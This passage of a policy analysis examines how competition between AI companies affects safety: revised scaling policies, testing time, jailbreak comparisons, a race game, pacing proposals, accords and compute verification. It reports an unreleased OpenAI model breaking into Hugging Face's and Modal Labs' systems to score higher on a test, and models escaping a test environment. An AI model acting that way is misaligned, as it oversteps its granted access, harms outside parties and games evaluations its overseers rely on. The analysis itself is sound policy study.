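| April 2026 | 3.2 | Lets the trust that helps oversee Anthropic request outside reviews of risk reports |
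| May 2026 | 3.3 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Requires Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from public risk reports; lets it show the full reports to as few as 200 employees |

Anthropic didn't blame competition for the earlier changes. It said the three-month interval had forced its staff to test often instead of thoroughly. It also admits that it finished one round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The change of May 2025 looks more convenient, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to meet it. It said the models of the time didn't justify protection against such insiders.

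Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example of the last problem, it cited a RAND report that found no company could yet protect its model weights against the most capable state hackers.

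None of these reasons would force a company without competitors to change its policy, because it could wait until it had better tests and security. A company with competitors could fall behind if it waited. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also argues that a pause could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. But it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". So it gave up the promise because of what it expected competition to do, before a rival had forced the choice.

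### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's new policy has two commitments to delay, both of which depend on competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which the company defines as those that could replace all its researchers at no more than five times the cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress.

The first commitment applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. This makes using a lead for safety part of a company's policy. But a company that is only two months ahead would probably not have this evidence, so the commitment might never apply.

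The second commitment applies if every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that its own AI is safe. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to. If even one of these competitors can't make that argument, the commitment doesn't apply.

Anthropic also promises a significant effort to adopt any better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at a similar or lower cost, but it doesn't have to delay a model to do so. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't commit to pausing.

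The critic thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as a question of trust, since the company abandoned commitments that other people may have relied on. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. He may be right that nobody could have written good rules in 2023 for the models of 2026. But competitors deciding whether to slow down have less reason than before to trust a promise from Anthropic to do the same.

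### Less time to test

In 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had made its safety reviews much shorter since GPT-4. Haste could explain this, but OpenAI's updated framework also relied more on automated tests, which can do the same work in less time. For example, a company that cut its reviews from 60 days to 10 while running ten times as many tests a day would run more tests in total, though it might still miss problems that only a person with time to explore would find.

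Rapid progress can also make safety testing less informative, even when companies do as much of it as before. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, though passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic therefore supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. If competition brings the next model forward by six months, a year-long study loses much of its value, even if the company spends as much on safety as before.

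Evidence about safety staff is disputed. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, weeks after the company's models broke out of a test environment. OpenAI denies this and says its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Neither account includes the number of people doing the work. The reported motive was to streamline the company before it sold shares to the public, which is a commercial pressure but not necessarily a response to a rival.

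### Chinese and American safety practice

In its paper on 2028, Anthropic uses several comparisons to argue that Chinese companies take less care. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety test results, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The other ten may have tested their models privately, but outsiders couldn't check.

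The US government's testing centre, CAISI, gave DeepSeek's R1-0528 and American models overtly malicious requests along with a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In April 2026, another assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was also far less likely than American frontier models to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction.

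A gap that large is unlikely to be an artifact of the test, although testing one jailbreak can't show how a model would respond to others. The result, which comes from CAISI rather than Anthropic, is strong evidence that DeepSeek's model had weaker protection against misuse.

It is harder to say whether competition caused the gap. American companies compete closely with one another, and their models still refuse far more often. Perhaps Chinese companies take less care because they are behind, which would fit Armstrong and colleagues' model. They also have less compute to spare for safety work. A developer that publishes its weights also has less reason to put much effort into refusals, because users can remove them.

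American companies that trail the frontier can help tell these explanations apart. If being behind is the main cause, they should also have weak safeguards, even when they have plenty of chips. If publishing weights matters most, a Chinese company's refusals should improve once it starts keeping its best models private. Anthropic reports that some Chinese companies now keep theirs private.

### People and language models in a race game

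Experiments can separate these causes better because researchers control the rules. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of people play the heads of two competing AI companies. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues describe the rules in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) and have language models play the same game.

In each round, both players choose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advances a company by 1.0 and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe moves also earn more points straight away:

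| Your move | Points if your rival is safe | Points if your rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race has nine rounds and nobody knows in advance when it will end. The company that is further ahead at the end wins 100 points. If the two are level, they share the points.

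The winner then risks losing everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of this is the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner that made three unsafe moves in nine rounds with a maximum risk of 60% would have a 20% chance of losing everything. A company that finishes behind keeps its points from the rounds, however many unsafe moves it made.

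If each player makes the same kind of move throughout, the average results are:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, a player does better by developing unsafely, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, two players who stay safe do much better than two who don't, but a player who expects an unsafe rival still does better by being unsafe. These two versions resemble the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

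Players can also switch between safe and unsafe moves. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a single unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe wins the whole prize and is worth 99.4 points on average. If the rival copies the unsafe move in the next round, the two tie and the first player averages only 54 points, less than the 59 from staying safe. Players in this game can therefore have a reason to stay safe if they observe and respond to each other's moves, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but a rival cannot respond to an unsafe move that happens to come in the last round.

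Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. At a maximum risk of 10%, the most common strategy was to always be unsafe. At 60%, it was to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90%, it was to start safe and then copy the rival. The simulation therefore predicts that people will take more care as the risk rises.

In the comparison that Domingos and Han had planned in advance, human players showed no clear difference between the 60% and 90% versions. When the researchers explored the data, they found that a player's unsafe choices were linked to the rival's last move, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first move. These links are weaker evidence than a planned test, because researchers who look for many patterns will find some by chance. But they suggest that the course of a race can matter more to people than the size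 of the risk.

In the game, an unsafe winner loses only its own points, whereas an unsafe winner of a race to transformative AI could harm everyone. A player in the game is therefore more like a company risking a ruinous product failure than one risking a global catastrophe. Players who knew that a disaster would hurt everyone might be more careful, or they might be less careful because they would bear only part of the harm.

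Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game, in races with two to five players. They first tested each model's understanding of the game with 41 kinds of question. Models could recall the rules well but still lose track of the score or miscalculate what a choice was worth. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or changing only the labels for the two moves, could change their later moves.

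The language models had no common strategy. Two models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could respond quite differently to a rival's moves or to falling behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, even though the game's rules make safety much less rewarding in larger races. When everyone plays safe, each company earns 1 point a round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 in a five-player one. These results are weak evidence about how companies behave, and are mainly a reason not to use language models as substitutes for people in this kind of experiment.

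### Safeguards that became stricter

Some safeguards have become stricter as competition has grown. Anthropic says its safety policy led it to build classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on this higher level of protection in May 2025 and says the burden was reasonable. In what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and some companies later added similar classifiers.

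Companies can also use safety to win customers. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files wants to know that the agent won't damage them. But customers have less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people, such as a biological attack. Competition may therefore make models more reliable without making a catastrophe much less likely.

Not all published safety reports result from competition. California, New York and the EU now require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet EU law. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, which goes further than its old policy, and outside experts will review some of the reports. But a report can reveal a danger without reducing it, and Anthropic describes its new safety goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

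The best evidence against a simple race to the bottom comes from OpenAI in the summer of 2026. One of its unreleased models broke into the systems of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Separately, OpenAI found signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might be its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, which it confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

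OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also began monitoring all reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools. If staff can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity.

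The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it checks and raises the cost of that work accordingly, so it counts as real safety effort in the formal models' sense. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety, and that it had committed to do so in its framework. This earlier commitment therefore seems to have changed what the company did during the race.

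However, two weeks is a quarter of the two-month lead in the earlier example of companies A and B, so a leader could pause that long without losing its place. The longer delay to the largest run is better evidence of restraint, but only a pause that let a competitor overtake OpenAI would show that the company puts safety ahead of winning.

OpenAI is also rewriting the framework that led to the pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of it dates from 2023, and models are now reaching capability levels that were hypothetical then. Anthropic also rewrote its policy shortly before its strictest requirements would have applied. The old rules may fit new models badly, but competition also gives companies a reason to loosen them. OpenAI's finished rewrite should help show which explanation is right, especially if it changes the clause about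 rivals or what the company must do at the Critical level.

### Commercial or national rivalry

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, treats commercial and national competition as separate ways of looking at AI. The two kinds of competition could also affect safety differently. A company may cut its tests to keep its customers, while a government that fears falling behind may let its companies do so.

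The policy documents are mostly evidence of commercial rivalry. OpenAI's clause refers to any "frontier AI developer" and Anthropic's commitments to any competitor. National rivalry appears in Anthropic's complaint that policy had shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth" while federal safety rules had made little progress. National rivalry probably better explains why governments haven't required safeguards than why a particular company weakened its own.

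Companies' internal dates and test records could show whether competition changes safety effort. Suppose a company usually spends 400 staff-days testing a new model but only 250 when a competitor has just announced a launch. That would suggest competition had reduced testing, provided that the models were similar and the company hadn't automated more of the work in between. Messages showing that managers moved a deadline because of the competitor would make the case much stronger. Most reporting counts the days between training and release, which can't show whether a shorter gap came from competition or better tools.

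To show an effect of national rivalry, researchers would need a change that affects Chinese companies but leaves competition among American ones much as it was. The November 2026 limits on rented computing may be such a change. If they set Chinese companies back, and American companies then test for longer while their domestic rivals stay as close as before, pressure from China was probably part of why they had been rushing. If testing doesn't change, American companies were probably more worried about one another. New laws or another serious incident could also lead to longer testing, so researchers would need to account for them.

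## Agreements to limit the speed of development

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors and does little to reduce the overall danger. An agreement can change this if it binds every serious competitor, limits the speed of development as well as providing for safety audits, and lets each party check that the others comply. No agreement that companies or governments made in 2026 limits speed, so none meets all three conditions.

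In Gan's model of three racing companies, if one company cut capability research from 50% of its compute to 10%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 68%. If all three made the same cut, it would fall to 52%.

Without a speed limit, audits lose part of their benefit, because the companies in the model respond to safer AI by racing harder. If better oversight made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 66%, rather than the 63% it would reach if the companies kept the same speed.

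Compliance with a speed limit needs to be checked because the prize for finishing first remains, and a company could still gain by secretly speeding up. A company has less reason to cheat if its rivals would find out soon enough to respond, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Proposals from inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

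The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, and their signatures don't commit their employers to anything. But John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. That could matter when each company would slow down if it expected the others to.

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

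He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models can, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuous access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
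2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify them.

Together, the three steps could meet all the conditions, but only the first has begun. Anthropic committed to it immediately and has since started working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators can check Anthropic's safety practices but not its compliance with a common speed limit, because none exists.

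In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) suggested five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without people), and pacing the frontier. The last two would add the missing limit on the speed of development. Legislators would have to define that limit in terms that inspectors can measure, such as the AI Futures Project's minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research.

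An American law could bind every American company but not Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Until China joins, his plan can therefore gain only as much time as the American lead allows.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. They agreed that companies developing frontier models should have four layers of control:

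- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to make the measures law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

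Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company can still spend as much compute on research as it likes and gains as much as before from finishing early. Making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change that. An audit might delay a particular model, since the companies are supposed to fix the problems they find, but the four layers don't require them to stop training in the meantime.

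The accord also does little to help competitors check on one another, because companies don't have to publish the results of their audits. The accord could still make a later speed limit easier to enforce, since the auditors would already be in place and would know how each company works.

### Why companies can't simply agree among themselves

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If three AI companies promised one another not to release a better model before June, a court might treat the promise as an illegal agreement to limit competition. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

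Shared safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law. Gan notes that the US Justice Department judges qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of condemning them automatically. But Gan also cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's concern that the regular meetings under the White House accord may raise antitrust problems.

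A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. Congress could also exempt pacing agreements from antitrust law, but the exemption would have to be narrow, since companies that meet to discuss research could also discuss prices. Gan's model doesn't include prices or customer demand, so it can't show that such an exemption would be harmless.

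### What governments have agreed

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). When they met again at the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (*‘Under human control’*, The Business Times, 2026).

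Both governments confirmed that the September summit produced a channel for handling AI incidents, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

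The US and Chinese presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after the US tightened its chip controls. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but they didn't define the term.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He added that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, in which American companies needed to keep their lead.

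| Subject | Status in early December 2026 | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Confirmed by both governments | Which incidents count, and what each government must tell the other |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Announced by the White House as agreed | Whether the talks will lead to any limits |
| Humans in major military decisions | Announced by Bessent as agreed | How either country will put it into practice |
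| "Minimum guardrails" | Reported after the Shenzhen meeting | What they require, and how anyone would check |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain | Whether any other country will sign |

None of these would slow AI development, but the incident channel could make the race less dangerous. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's systems, China might mistake it for an attack. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation if Chinese officials believed it.

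Britain's proposal is broader. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
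- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third aims would help with checking, but the list doesn't include a speed limit. The G20 is a promising place to seek an agreement because both the United States and China belong to it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both countries' support.

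Britain also plans to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That could prevent conflicting rules, but if the talks stall, Britain will have neither an agreement nor a law. An early test will come in mid-December, when the G20 leaders, including Trump and Xi, are due to meet in Miami. Britain's AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of new international standards before then.

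### What inspectors could see

Many proposals for verification start with a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines the threshold as the amount of compute above which a developer could break the agreement, measured in total operations or in operations per second. Inspectors would have to check all compute above the threshold and lower the threshold over time, because developers keep finding more efficient methods. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer would need only an eighth as much after three years.

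To apply a threshold, inspectors need to know where the chips are, and small errors matter. By one count, China had 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025. If inspectors located 99% of them, they would miss 46,000. If the missed chips were as fast as those in the earlier example of a 65-day training run, they could finish the same run in about 23 days.

A site with 46,000 chips would be hard to hide, though. If each chip used as much power as those at Abilene, the site would need about 90 megawatts. If the chips were spread over 20 sites, each site would need less than 5 megawatts and be much less conspicuous, but the chips would work together less efficiently on one large model.

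*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly expects inspectors to know about large clusters of chips but possibly miss small, secret data centres. It adds that cheats would also want to use the large monitored clusters, because these provide so much of the available compute. Using them would give inspectors another chance to catch the cheats.

Governments could begin inspecting data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes as a model the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, keep accounts of nuclear material, and use cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. But inspections are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of AI audit, which would include taking sample chips apart and watching constantly for deception, isn't yet feasible.

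Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a short digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre, along with the time. The owner declares what work the chips did, and inspectors can later ask for proof that it matches the fingerprints. The fingerprints alone don't reveal the data, which helps protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to decide whether the declared work broke the rules.

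Limits on using AI to do AI research would be especially hard to verify from outside a company, because running 10,000 copies of a model to design its successor uses chips in much the same way as running 10,000 copies for customers. Evaluators embedded in the company could tell the difference because they can see what the copies are working on. Embedding evaluators would be much harder between countries, since neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's experts the access an employee has to its best AI.

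Inspectors could verify a limit on the largest training runs with reasonable confidence, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips and a lot of electricity. Critics who say that nobody can verify a limit are right about much of the research, since a scientist can test a promising idea on a few dozen chips that no realistic inspection would find. An agreement covering the largest runs would therefore slow progress without stopping it.

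### Who would gain from a slower frontier

Another objection is that pacing protects the companies already in front. If a newcomer is six months behind the leader and a law makes everyone work at half speed, the newcomer needs a year to reach the leader's current level, so the lead doubles. The leader can also use the compute this frees up from research to serve more customers. Anthropic has much to gain from such a rule, since its leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to Basu.

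But the effect depends on how the rule is designed. If it slowed only the leader to half speed and let the newcomer work at full speed until it caught up, the lead would disappear in a year. Such a rule would be hard to describe as protection for incumbents. Legislators could also exempt companies well behind the frontier from the most expensive audits.

Many people also fear that pacing would let China take the lead. Amodei replies that the United States would not necessarily lose its lead if pacing were coordinated, and he wants to keep export controls in place while seeking an agreement. *America First* argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model, so it might be able to slow down without China's cooperation. That could work for as long as the US lead lasts, which current estimates put at months.

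The American lead in compute could also make an agreement safer for the United States, since China would need longer to catch up by cheating. But the same lead makes it harder to persuade China to sign. If both countries slowed down while the United States continued to deny China the best American chips, China would be agreeing to stay behind. American negotiators would probably have to offer something in return, such as access to more chips or a share of the benefits of advanced AI.

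The Toda Peace Institute objects that even successful coordination among democracies would leave out too much of the world. It wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification, and it wants an international body with the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. The United States and China could slow frontier development without such a body, because nearly all the leading companies are American or Chinese. They would still need other countries' help to find chips, since their companies can rent or build data centres abroad.
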